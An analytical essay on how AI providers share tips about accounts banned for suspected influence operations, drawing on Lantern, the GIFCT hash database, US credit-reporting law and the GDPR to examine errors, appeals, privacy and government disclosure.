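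Under one of Lantern's newer rules, when a suspected offender is a child, companies must take extra care to verify the basis for sharing a signal and send it only to the company it concerns. A similar rule would work well for AI providers when a suspected propagandist might be a journalist or an activist.

### Referrals to governments

OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it had shared threat intelligence about the Storm-2035 accounts with government, political campaigns and industry. It did not publish what it sent, and it did not publish the contents of its referrals in the October 2026 cases either.

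A company can warn officials about an operation's methods without identifying anyone. If it shares a name, that person could face questioning, a refused visa or a police file they never see. A political campaign that learned a persistent critic was a suspected foreign operative might be tempted to publicize the suspicion before anyone had tested it.

BSR reported that Lantern participants promise not to accept signals from government officials, to challenge official attempts to gain access, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days. But the investigation that led Meta to share signals with Block began with a request from law enforcement, so official suspicion can still enter the exchange through a company's own inquiry. This was useful in the Meta case, but it would be dangerous if a repressive state sent a provider a forged dossier about an exile. If the provider accepted the dossier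 and banned the exile, the next company might learn only that a competitor had found an influence operative.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a company examines an account when the odds that it belongs to an operative are 1 to 1,000. The company's own evidence is 100 times as likely if the user is an operative as if the user is genuine. The odds rise to 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent. Another company then sends a tip that would also be worth a factor of 100 on its own. The new odds are

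(1 / 1,000) × 100 × *k*,

where *k* is how much the tip adds to what the company already knows.

If the tip is independent, *k* is 100, the odds become 10 to 1, and the probability is 91 percent. But if the other company became suspicious because of the same VPN, foreign phone number and language, *k* is 1 and the probability stays at 9 percent.

| How much the tip adds (*k*) | Example | Probability of an operative |
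|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same traits, seen by another company | 9% |
| 3 | The same traits and a weak new one | 23% |
| 10 | The same traits and one good new piece of evidence | 50% |
| 100 | Entirely separate evidence of equal weight | 91% |

In the worst case, a company that treats the tips as independent will believe that ten of every 11 users in this position are operatives, when only one is. If it bans all 11 and tells a third company, that company may see the same traits itself and count them three times, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that each user is an operative. The true probability is still 9 percent. The first company may then hear that two others agree with it.

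Journalists and activists in repressive states are especially exposed to this error because they take the same precautions with every service. An Iranian reporter who hides their location from OpenAI will hide it from Anthropic too, so if both companies are suspicious of the reporter, the hidden location may be the only reason.

Agreement between companies can still be good evidence. In one Lantern case, signals Meta shared matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, and the Tech Coalition wrote that this reinforced confidence in the earlier decisions. That confidence was probably justified, since each company could see conduct on its own service. If all three had relied on one shared list of suspicious traits, the match would have shown only that they used the same list.

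The receiver needs to know what a tip is based on. A provider could state the kind of evidence it has, such as text that matched a fake account's posts, and whether the suspicion came from somebody else. Companies that trust each other with account identifiers can probably share this too. Lantern already has a tag for signals that a company has reported to the authorities, so a tag for the origin of a suspicion should be feasible.

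### How an appeal can stop at one company

A freelance translator might unknowingly work for a covert operation and use both ChatGPT and Claude under one email address.

1. OpenAI finds the translator's text on the operation's website, closes the account and sends the email address to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic finds a Claude account with that address, sees similar translations and closes it too. The notice does not mention OpenAI.
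3. The translator appeals to OpenAI with invoices and a reference from another client. OpenAI accepts the explanation and restores the ChatGPT account.
4. The person who decided the appeal may not know that an investigator sent a tip, so nobody tells Anthropic.
5. The translator appeals to Anthropic, where the file still contains OpenAI's original suspicion and nothing about its change of mind.

The translator could fix this by showing Anthropic the message from OpenAI, but only if they guess that the two bans are connected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly committed to correcting tips after a successful appeal.

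Under Article 19 of the EU's GDPR, a company that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Restoring an account may not count as correcting data, so a user in the EU would do better to ask the provider explicitly to correct or erase its assessment that they belong to an influence operation, and to ask who received it.

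A correction should not oblige the other companies to restore the account automatically. If it did, someone running a real operation could appeal, deceive one reviewer, and regain access everywhere. A provider may also restore an account because the evidence was weak, without being convinced that the user is genuine. The correction should explain why the account was restored, so that each company can review its own ban without the discredited evidence.

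### The credit-reporting model

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 addresses a similar problem. It regulates agencies that collect information about consumers and supply it to lenders, landlords and employers. A mistake in one agency's file can lead many businesses to refuse the same person, who may have no idea why. The Act provides for notice and gives people a way to dispute errors and have them corrected.

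| Stage | US credit reporting | An equivalent for banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it | The provider tells the user that another company's information contributed to the ban, and names the company |
| Dispute | The agency must investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and pass the complaint to its source | The company that sent the tip reviews it by a fixed deadline |
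| Correction | The agency must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it cannot verify | The sender corrects or withdraws the tip with everyone who received it, and they review their own bans |

The rule on unverifiable information is particularly useful. If a lender can no longer support its claim about a debt, the agency has to remove the claim, even if nobody has proved it false. Under a similar rule, a provider that had deleted the conversations behind a tip would have to withdraw the tip. The Act also requires a source that confirms a mistake after a dispute to inform the other national agencies it had told, so the consumer does not have to find them all.

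Under a less well-known rule, if a lender refuses someone personal credit because of information that didn't come from an agency, that person can ask in writing what kind of information it was. A user whom one provider bans after a direct tip from another is in a similar situation.

The Act almost certainly doesn't apply to AI providers' tips. It covers decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and employment, and it generally excludes a company's account of its own dealings with a customer. It could still serve as a model for new rules or voluntary commitments.

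*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows the harm a careless match can cause. TransUnion, a national credit agency, compared consumers' first and last names with a US government list that includes suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after receiving a false alert about him. The Supreme Court allowed claims over the alerts from the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses, but not from another 6,332 whose misleading alerts had stayed in its files. The Court reasoned that passing on the alert made the harm concrete enough to sue over. Sending a tip about an account therefore deserves at least as much care as banning it.

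A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that about one in five consumers had a credit report error that an agency corrected after a dispute. Most people presumably never check their reports. A banned user at least knows that something has happened, but needs to be told that another company was involved.

A provider could delay both this notice and the ban notice while it investigates a cluster. Once the investigation is over, naming the company that sent the tip would reveal little to an operator who had lost accounts at both companies within days.

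Providers could start by keeping a list of who received each tip and checking it whenever an appeal succeeds. There are few publicized influence cases, so the list would probably be short.

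## What a shared terrorism database has shown about errors and appeals

AI providers have published nothing about how often their tips about banned accounts are wrong. Social media companies have been sharing information about suspected terrorist and violent extremist material for much longer. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, has a database of hashes of such files. Outsiders have examined it several times, and their complaints are a good guide to what could go wrong with a shared record of suspected propagandists.

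### How a file gets into the database

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), sharing works like this:

1. A member company finds a video, image or document on its service that it considers terrorist or violent extremist material.
2. It computes a hash of the file.
3. It checks the file against GIFCT's taxonomy, the published rules on what belongs in the database.
4. If the file qualifies, the company uploads the hash with labels, such as the group responsible or the type of behavior. It does not share the file or any user data.
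5. When somebody posts a file on another member's service, that company hashes the new file and looks for a match.
6. If there is a match, the company sends the file to a human reviewer and then applies its own policies.

The last step describes how GIFCT expects a match to work, but each member decides how to use the database. Adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another company's service.

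The database holds two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel does, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar-looking files similar codes. PDQ, a perceptual method that Facebook released in 2019, reduces an image to 256 bits. Two unrelated images differ in about half of those bits, and a common rule treats images as a match if 31 or fewer differ. A looser rule would catch more cropped or recolored copies, but also more innocent pictures. Engineers can measure this error by running the method on a million ordinary photographs. Measuring how often a company wrongly labeled a file as terrorist is much harder.

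### What the database contains

| End of year | Hashes | Distinct items | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.1m | 370,000 | 280,000 | 90,000 |
| 2024 | 2.3m | 408,000 | 330,000 | 78,000 |
| 2025 | 2.4m | 408,000 | 329,000 | 79,000 |

The earliest figures come from GIFCT (2022). The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed the same. Most of the new hashes were probably for altered copies of known files, although some may have been for new items that replaced removed ones.

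One event can produce a large number of entries. In 2022, two attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of a killing. The database now contains 119,764 hashes labeled with that attack, about 5 percent of its total. If a company mislabeled a video that spread as widely, it would have to find and correct thousands of entries, including some that other companies had uploaded.

At first, members could add to the database only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIS. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT began accepting attackers' footage of their own violence. After a 2021 review, it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda and web addresses that lead to banned material.

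Widening the rules made sense because the UN list left out white supremacist killers and concentrated suspicion on Muslims, but the new rules depend more on judgment. Reasonable people will disagree much more often about whether a video glorifies an attack than about whether a listed group produced it. About 92 percent of hashes now carry a label for behavior, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Only about 2 percent are for imminent credible threats.

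### Which AI providers belong

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic joined that year, and X, formerly Twitter, left to focus on its own safety work. GIFCT counts five members that offer AI services. Google, Microsoft and Meta are probably among them, since all three run AI models. OpenAI is not among the 13 companies that joined in 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic is not on GIFCT's list of companies that use the hash database or are connecting to it. Those companies mainly host content that users post, and Claude users don't publish to an audience in the same way. Anthropic probably benefits more from GIFCT's briefings and attack alerts than from the database.

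One kind of alert comes close to sharing information about a person. GIFCT's framework, revised in September 2025, lets it declare a "Digital Footprint Incident" when an attacker had a significant online presence but did not film the attack. It did so that month after an attack in Evergreen, Colorado. Violence that has already happened is a much stronger reason to share information than an AI provider's belief that a user works for a foreign government. GIFCT's published rules do not cover influence operations.

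### Two reviews and what changed

GIFCT commissioned its main human rights review from BSR, the consultancy that later assessed Lantern, the child-safety exchange. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) drew on member companies and about 40 other people and organizations. GIFCT paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

Their main worry was that companies would remove too much, including journalism, political speech and records of human rights abuses. Some interviewees feared that small companies would accept matches without checking because they lacked staff. People who knew small companies said they often do check, because without automated moderation they have to look at the file. The assessment does not settle which happens more often, and it probably varies by company.

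| BSR's recommendation in 2021 | What GIFCT has reported since |
|---|---|
| A person approves every hash before a company adds it | The published steps do not mention this check |
| Every company using the database offers appeals | GIFCT requires members to accept user appeals |
| Repeated disputes automatically block a hash | Members can record disagreement, with no automatic block described |
| Outsiders review the hashes every year | GIFCT sampled hashes itself in 2022, and a research center reviewed the system in 2024 |
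| GIFCT publishes the number of disputed hashes and of those removed after appeals | The 2025 report gives neither |
| Members report removals and appeals that result from matches | Members must publish takedown figures "in general" |
| GIFCT considers a board that includes people from outside the companies | Two more companies joined the board for 2026 |

GIFCT also published a human rights policy, and its own staff took over management of the database, which Facebook had hosted. The changes to appeals and oversight are weaker. A company can meet the membership rule by offering a general appeals process, even if it never tells a user that a shared hash was involved.

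The research center was START, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism at the University of Maryland. In 2024 it led a working group of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organizations. The group made recommendations on accuracy and transparency, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement them during 2025.

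GIFCT drew on the group's findings when it built Compass, a portal that gives members research and guidance. Members can mark whether they agree with a hash's labels and its inclusion, but the share of hashes with such feedback was about 2 percent at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

Companies still hold the power to change this. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, and the members elect up to two more companies. A committee with a civil society majority advises the board. In November 2026, GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, which might strengthen that advice.

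### Why nobody knows the error rate

Suppose a human rights researcher posts a clip of an execution with commentary, and a company removes it because it matches a hash. If the researcher appeals and the company restores the clip, the company can mark its disagreement in the database, where other members can see it. But Allison-Hope and colleagues found in 2021 that only the company that contributed a hash could remove it. If that company does nothing, the researcher may have to appeal again on the next service.

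This is better than the position of someone an AI provider bans on another company's tip, because GIFCT members at least have a shared place to record disagreement, though they have commented on only 2 percent of hashes. Most of that feedback is favorable, but it doesn't show that the other hashes are sound, because members choose which hashes to comment on and have little reason to look at one that never matches anything.

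A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent reviewers looked at the files behind 1,000 random hashes and found 30 mistakes, they could put the rate at 3 percent, give or take about one percentage point. They would need to measure separately how often a correctly labeled file leads a company to remove legitimate reporting.

Outside review of the database is difficult because GIFCT does not have the files behind the hashes. Allison-Hope and colleagues reported near-consensus that such review was needed but disagreement about how to do it. Each contributor could keep its own archive for reviewers, or GIFCT could create a central one, which critics feared would be a "honeypot" for attackers. Reviewers could also compare the hashes with an existing collection of terrorist material. This would be easier, but they would learn little about files missing from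 that collection.

Companies also delete the content they remove. Members may withdraw a hash once they no longer hold the original, but GIFCT does not describe this as a requirement. Some hashes could therefore stay in the database after the only copy that would show whether they were correct has been deleted.

### Lost evidence from Syria

In 2017, YouTube expanded its use of machine learning to find extremist videos. Syrian groups documenting the war soon lost videos and, in some cases, whole channels. YouTube restored some of them after complaints. The Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, later found that about a fifth of the roughly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had collected were no longer online by June 2020. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media items cited in its reports and found that 619 had disappeared.

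These losses matter because a perpetrator's footage can be both propaganda and evidence. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on execution videos that had circulated on social media. A reviewer looking only for graphic violence would have had good reason to remove them.

The figures are strong evidence that records of war crimes disappear from platforms, but weak evidence that the GIFCT database is responsible. Some users delete their own videos, and YouTube's classifiers can remove a video without any shared hash. Nobody has published a count of Syrian videos that companies removed because of a GIFCT match. The database could make a loss harder to repair, because an activist who reposts a deleted clip on another platform may find that it matches a shared hash there.

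Allison-Hope and colleagues heard that US law let companies keep most removed content for only 90 days unless the authorities asked them to preserve it. They wanted GIFCT to argue for a legal exception for evidence. Few people they consulted wanted GIFCT to run an archive itself, and some investigators had too much preserved material to search. AI providers face a similar choice about a banned user's conversations, because deleting everything quickly may destroy evidence that would have cleared the user.

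### "Content cartels"

The legal scholar evelyn douek made the broadest criticism in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). When large platforms decide together what to remove, douek argued, they gain power over speech without becoming more accountable for it. Cooperation can spread one company's mistake, press smaller companies to adopt the standards of larger ones, and make a contested decision look like a consensus. The essay treated coordinated inauthentic behavior as another area where companies were starting to cooperate.

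BSR's evidence partly supports the worry that the largest companies set the standard for everyone else. A few large companies contributed most of the hashes, and small members relied on the database much more heavily than large ones, which used it mainly as a source of tips.

GIFCT's best reply is that members keep their own policies and make their own decisions. X's departure also shows that a founding member can leave. But that independence means less in practice if a reviewer with 200 files to check sees a terrorism label and approves the removal in a few seconds. GIFCT does not publish figures on how often members reject a match, which would show how independent they are.

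douek did not argue that companies should never cooperate. Child abuse images remain the easiest case for sharing hashes, and influence operations are further from it than terrorism is. Two companies that see the same anonymous political account can disagree about whether it is deceptive, even if they agree on every fact.

### The adult performers' lawsuit

In February 2022, three adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used competing sites on Meta's list of "dangerous individuals or organizations", which normally covers terrorists. Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms* reports that they also alleged that Meta shared this information through the GIFCT database, so that other platforms demoted the performers too. Meta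 and OnlyFans called the claims meritless. GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for them.

Judge William Alsup allowed the case against Meta to proceed in November 2022 (Poritz, 2022, *Meta Fails to Shake Performers' OnlyFans 'Bribery' Lawsuit*). According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that employing people in moderation teams "predictably and plausibly creates the risk" that some will deliberately remove content wrongfully. In 2023 he dismissed OnlyFans' British parent company from the case for lack of jurisdiction.

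Meta won in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024) reports that the performers had failed to show that Meta interfered with their contracts or broke unfair competition law. Judge Alsup also admonished Meta, and *Judge Says 'No Choice' But To Grant Judgment To Meta* (Mealey's, 2024) quotes his reference to its "questionable recordkeeping".

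The allegation about the database remains unproven, and the case is not evidence that anyone planted anything, but it does show how hard such a claim is to test. If each entry had come with a record of who added it, who approved it and why, Meta could have answered the claim more easily, and a performer with a valid complaint would have had evidence to cite.

Even if the allegation had been true, a planted hash would have done limited damage. A hash of a performer's photograph matches only that photograph and close copies, and a reviewer who opened the matching file would see that it had nothing to do with terrorism. The damage from a planted email address would not be limited to one piece of content, and a reviewer might find nothing that obviously disproved the accusation.

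### Would the same system work for accounts?

| | Hash of a file | Signal about an account |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A file, whoever posts it | An account, and often a person |
| What another company finds after a match | The same file or a similar one | A user who may have done nothing wrong there |
| What the original decision rested on | Mostly what the file shows | An inference about who the user is and whom they work for |
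| How it ages | The file stays the same, though its meaning may change | Phone numbers, email accounts and employers change |
| What a mistake blocks | Copies of one file | Potentially everything the person does on the service |
| How the user can answer | By explaining the file or why they posted it | By proving a negative, often without seeing the evidence |

The most important difference is that a company with a matching file can check the file itself, even if the original contributor has deleted its copy. A provider that receives a suspect email address may find a Claude account containing only recipes and a few translations. This could mean that the tip was wrong, or that the operative did the political work elsewhere. The provider can't tell which without the evidence behind the tip.

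The difference is smaller for files whose meaning depends on context. A militia and a researcher may post the same execution clip for different reasons, so the company still has to judge the person who posted it. But the researcher can usually explain the context without revealing a source or a hidden location, while an exiled journalist accused of running fake personas may have to reveal both.

Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, reports that a GIFCT group of safety staff also recommended more sharing of "non-hashed" signals, with safeguards and advice from human rights specialists. Extremists divide their activity among several services, so each company sees only part of it. GIFCT has written a new information-sharing agreement to prepare for this sharing. Its plans for 2026 included work on sharing web addresses and on "user journey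 mapping", which presumably means tracing how people move between services.

AI providers have the same good argument for sharing tips about influence operations. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among specialists, warns that adding usernames and other identifiers raises the risk of misidentifying people. It also warns that companies may gradually use signals for unintended purposes, and that mistakes are more likely to harm Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages.

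One participant thought that not using these systems probably carried larger human rights risks than using them, especially for protecting children and preventing violence. That argument is convincing for a livestreamed murder or an adult grooming children on two platforms, but much less so for an influence operation that has reached almost nobody, where a provider could share only the operation's web addresses and sample posts.

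AI providers could still usefully copy some of GIFCT's practices, such as publishing rules for what they may share about an account and letting recipients record disagreement where the others can see it. They should not leave removal to the original contributor, as GIFCT and Lantern do. A successful appeal at one provider should suspend the signal for the others until someone has reviewed it. GIFCT would find this hard with 2.4 million hashes, but AI providers would probably have far fewer signals to review.

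Account signals also need an expiry date. If 90 percent of the phone numbers providers share belong to operatives, and one number in ten passes to a new person each year, only about 66 percent would still belong to an operative after three years (0.9 × 0.9³). If signals expired after a year, the share would never fall below 81 percent. These figures are invented, and the real decline could be faster, since operatives who have just lost an account have good reason to abandon the number. It may then pass to someone uninvolved, such as a student opening a first ChatGPT account.

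## What sharing costs in privacy

A tip about a banned account can include more than a phone number. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the contents of their tips, but their privacy policies list what they hold about users. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists all the data in the table below and allows OpenAI to share personal data with "industry peers". Most of the data in the table can expose someone besides the account holder.

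| Data | What another company could learn | Who else it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Which of its own customers is the same person | Colleagues who share a newsroom mailbox |
| Phone number | The same, and usually a country | The relative who lent the number |
| Network address | A rough location, sometimes a household | Everyone in the same office or on the same VPN |
| Device identifier | That two accounts use one laptop or phone | Anyone who borrows the device |
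| Payment details | Often a legal name | The donor or friend who paid |
| Prompts and files | What the user was working on or worried about | Anybody the user mentioned |

The last row shows the main difference between AI accounts and social media accounts. A reporter's posts are already public, but their chats contain what they decided not to publish. If a reporter uploads an interview with a prison guard for translation, the file might include the guard's name, shift times and complaints about a superior. The guard never agreed to OpenAI's terms and has no way of knowing that OpenAI holds the interview.

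Some features give providers more data. If a user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads information from the address book, including details of people who don't use its services. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's inputs under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's privacy policy. A reporter who connects a mailbox may therefore have given Anthropic several years of correspondence with sources.

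Quoting the chats as evidence in a tip would expose the guard, so the sender should name only the kind of evidence it has.

### Why hashing a phone number does not hide it

A company might offer to hash identifiers before sharing them, as social media companies do with terrorist images. Hashing protects an image fairly well because nobody can list every possible image, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and find the one that matches.

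Iranian mobile numbers have ten digits after the country code and begin with 9, so there are at most 10⁹, or one billion, of them. One processor core in an ordinary laptop can compute roughly 10 million hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard method. Hashing every mobile number in Iran would take

10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds.

A good gaming graphics card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second, so it would hash every possible number in a twentieth of a second. The results would fill about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone with those results could then look up the number behind any hash.

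The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned companies for years that hashing does not make personal information anonymous, and its staff wrote in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that companies should not claim it does. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, which gives a billion possibilities, and FTC staff estimated that a computer can now reverse their hashes "in a matter of seconds".

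Email addresses are harder to list, but a partner can hash its own customers' addresses and see which ones match. The FTC alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were. Facebook then allegedly used the information to target advertisements at people who had sought counseling.

If engineers add a secret value to each phone number before hashing, an outsider who steals the list can't reverse the hashes. But partners need the same secret to find matches, so any of them still could. A deliberately slow hashing method helps a little more. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one core would need about three years to cover Iran's phone numbers, but 1,000 rented cores would need only about 28 hours. That might deter a bored employee but not an intelligence service.

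### Leaks and misuse by a partner

Each additional company that holds a list of suspected operatives adds to the chance that it leaks. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance of leaking the list in a year, a figure invented for illustration. If six companies each keep it for three years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30 percent. This assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all used the same contractor.

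There appears to be no publicly known leak of a list like this from an AI provider. The nearest example is from the chat service Discord, which disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had taken images of government IDs. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that only people who had dealt with Discord's support or safety staff were affected. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, according to Fortune (2026). But Proton reports that 5CA denied handling the IDs or being hacked, and that the hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos. When data passes through several companies, the people it describes may not find out which company lost it.

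An employee can also misuse data without any breach. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Abouammo had looked up the account details of people who criticized the Saudi government. A list of accounts suspected of hidden political work would be even more useful to such an employee, because some of the accounts would belong to exiles whom a provider had mistaken for propagandists.

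### Disclosure to governments

Governments ask AI providers for user data increasingly often. OpenAI reported many more requests for the first half of 2026 than for the second half of 2024 or of 2025.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

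Non-content requests are for details such as a name, email address or payment record. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and the model's answers. Emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It reports US national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that period.

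Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same six months. It gave data in response to seven of 20 non-content requests and both content requests, which together covered eight accounts.

The numbers are small for services with so many users, and neither company breaks them down by the kind of suspicion. They also count only disclosures that governments requested, which leaves out the ones that matter most to someone accused of covert influence. OpenAI (2026) promises to answer a government's request only under valid legal process consistent with international human rights law, or in an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise, and says it will tell the user unless the law forbids it or a rare exception applies. But these promises don't apply when a provider contacts the police first. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it share data with authorities if it decides "in our sole discretion"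 that a user broke its terms. Anthropic's July policy requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for example to enforce its terms, and its previous policy gave it similar discretion.

OpenAI could therefore have referred dozens of people to governments in the October 2026 cases without any of those referrals appearing in the table. Publishing a separate count of voluntary referrals, including how many named a person, would fill this gap without giving operators any information.

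Sharing data with other companies also gives governments more places to request it. If OpenAI sends a translator's email address to a competitor, police can subpoena the competitor. The translator might have no account there, so the competitor would have nobody to notify. Private litigants can also request data, since OpenAI (2026) accepts valid requests for user data in civil cases, though it notifies users beforehand where it legally can.

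### What threat reports reveal

Threat reports rarely name ChatGPT users, but they can describe users' work in detail. In its June 2026 report on two Chinese clusters, OpenAI summarized a work report that a user had uploaded and listed the subjects users had sought risk assessments on, including school bullying.

If the users were operatives, the public has a strong interest in knowing what they did, and they have a weak claim to privacy about running fake accounts. Publishing would do much more harm if the provider were mistaken. Suppose a journalist in Shanghai uploaded a leaked police report for translation, and the provider mistook the journalist for the report's author. The police would learn from a published summary which document had leaked, and perhaps which office it came from. They could then look for the source without learning the journalist's name.

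Quoted text can identify people as well. In February 2026, OpenAI showed posts on X and Telegram that matched comments a user had generated. One batch of seven comments produced six tweets from six accounts. Anyone can search for a quoted post and find who published it. Finding a fake persona this way is harmless, but finding a genuine user would connect their public account to their private prompts.

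The same report covered "Manuel Godsin", an invented academic whose byline appeared on articles in African news outlets. OpenAI found Godsin's supposed photograph on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. OpenAI did not name the student, who may have had a picture stolen, but it gave readers enough detail to start looking for the student. It could have written that the photograph belonged to somebody else and left out the city and field of study.

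Before publishing, a provider could ask someone outside the investigation to read the draft as if the accusation were wrong and remove any detail that would then endanger a user or a source. This would delay publication by a day or two and remove some vivid examples.

### Identity checks as the price of an appeal

A wrongly accused user may have to give a provider more data to clear their name. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* said the requirement applies to a "small subset of users" whom the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a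 way to appeal. OpenAI may also ask for a government ID, and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

Checking ID is a reasonable way to catch someone pretending to be an American voter, but it does little to separate a Chinese dissident from a Chinese police contractor, because both have Chinese passports. An ID proves who someone is, but the dispute in an influence case is usually about whom they work for. An ID also reveals the person's nationality, and for a pseudonymous reporter, checking it creates a record that links their legal name to the account.

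Some exiles can't provide the required ID, because Anthropic does not accept expired documents and Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023. A driver's license from the country of refuge would be accepted, but recent arrivals are unlikely to have one.

Anthropic doesn't train models on the images, and it promises to share them only with its fraud prevention partners unless valid legal process requires otherwise. This promise is narrower than the general disclosure clause in its privacy policy, so a cautious user would want it written there too. The help page gives no deadline for Persona to delete an ID. When Discord tested Persona in early 2026, it limited storage to seven days, according to Fortune. Discord dropped Persona after users objected. The Next Web also mentions a separate incident in which about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a US government-authorized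 system, though it is unclear what they contained.

A newsroom can expose fewer of its staff by verifying as an organization. Anthropic then asks for its legal name, address, registration number and one person's ID, so an editor in Berlin could provide the ID and keep the staff in Istanbul and Tehran out of Persona's files. For an individual, a reference from a digital security helpline would often be better evidence than a passport, because helpline staff know something about the person's work.

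### How long providers keep a banned user's data

If an automated system flags a chat from a consumer account as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). It may also use flagged chats to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it may keep data from banned accounts to protect its services, with no set time limit.

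The gap between Anthropic's two retention periods is a problem for accuracy. From the third year to the seventh, the company could hold a score suggesting that someone broke the rules without the conversation that produced it. If a user challenged the score then, neither the user nor the reviewer could check it against the conversation. If Anthropic has to keep the score longer than the text, it could at least stop using the score against the user or sending it to anyone after deleting the text.

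Deleting all the data immediately would also be unfair, since the chats may be the best evidence that the user is genuine. A banned reporter who wants to protect sources has to choose between deleting the chats and keeping that evidence. Anthropic's appeal form requires a login, so a reporter who deletes the account first probably gives up the appeal, and the deletion may not remove the flagged chats. It would be better for the provider to lock the data when it bans the account, open it only for an appeal or a legal demand, and delete it when the appeal period ends.

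### What the GDPR requires before one company tells another

The GDPR lets companies share personal data without consent, but it requires a legal basis, a defined purpose and, in most cases, notice to the person.

Where no law obliges it to act, OpenAI's legal basis for processing data to prevent abuse, including data from trusted partners, is "legitimate interests". Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, gave the same basis. To rely on it, a company must have a real interest, the sharing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. Stopping a covert operation easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show if the company sent a user's email address when it could have sent a website address. People can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

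A provider's legitimate interests may not be enough to justify sharing political material. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition can also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A provider has a good argument that a paid propagandist's comments don't reveal the writer's opinions. But if the user was wrongly accused, the comments are their real views, and the provider may have shared them unlawfully.

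A company that collects data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. Users can expect security to be one of the purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both list it. But a recipient that used a tip to train models, set prices or screen job applicants would need a separate justification. Members of any exchange should put limits on reuse in their contract, since the person the tip is about won't be in a position to enforce them.

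A company that shares user data must tell users who receives it, or at least the categories of recipient, and a privacy policy that says only "industry peers" barely does this. Under Article 14, a company that gets personal data from somebody else must tell the person what it has and where it came from, normally within a month. It may withhold this information if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. That exception would cover an ongoing investigation, but it is much harder to justify silence under it after every account in the cluster is closed.

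Hashing or coding data doesn't remove these duties. National Law Review describes a case in which an EU body replaced the names of shareholders and creditors with codes before sending their information to an outside assessor. In September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the judgment of the lower General Court and sent the case back to it. The Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone, but that the sender still has to tell people about the recipient. An AI provider that receives a hashed phone number can usually check it against its own customers, so it would struggle to argue that the number is anonymous to it.

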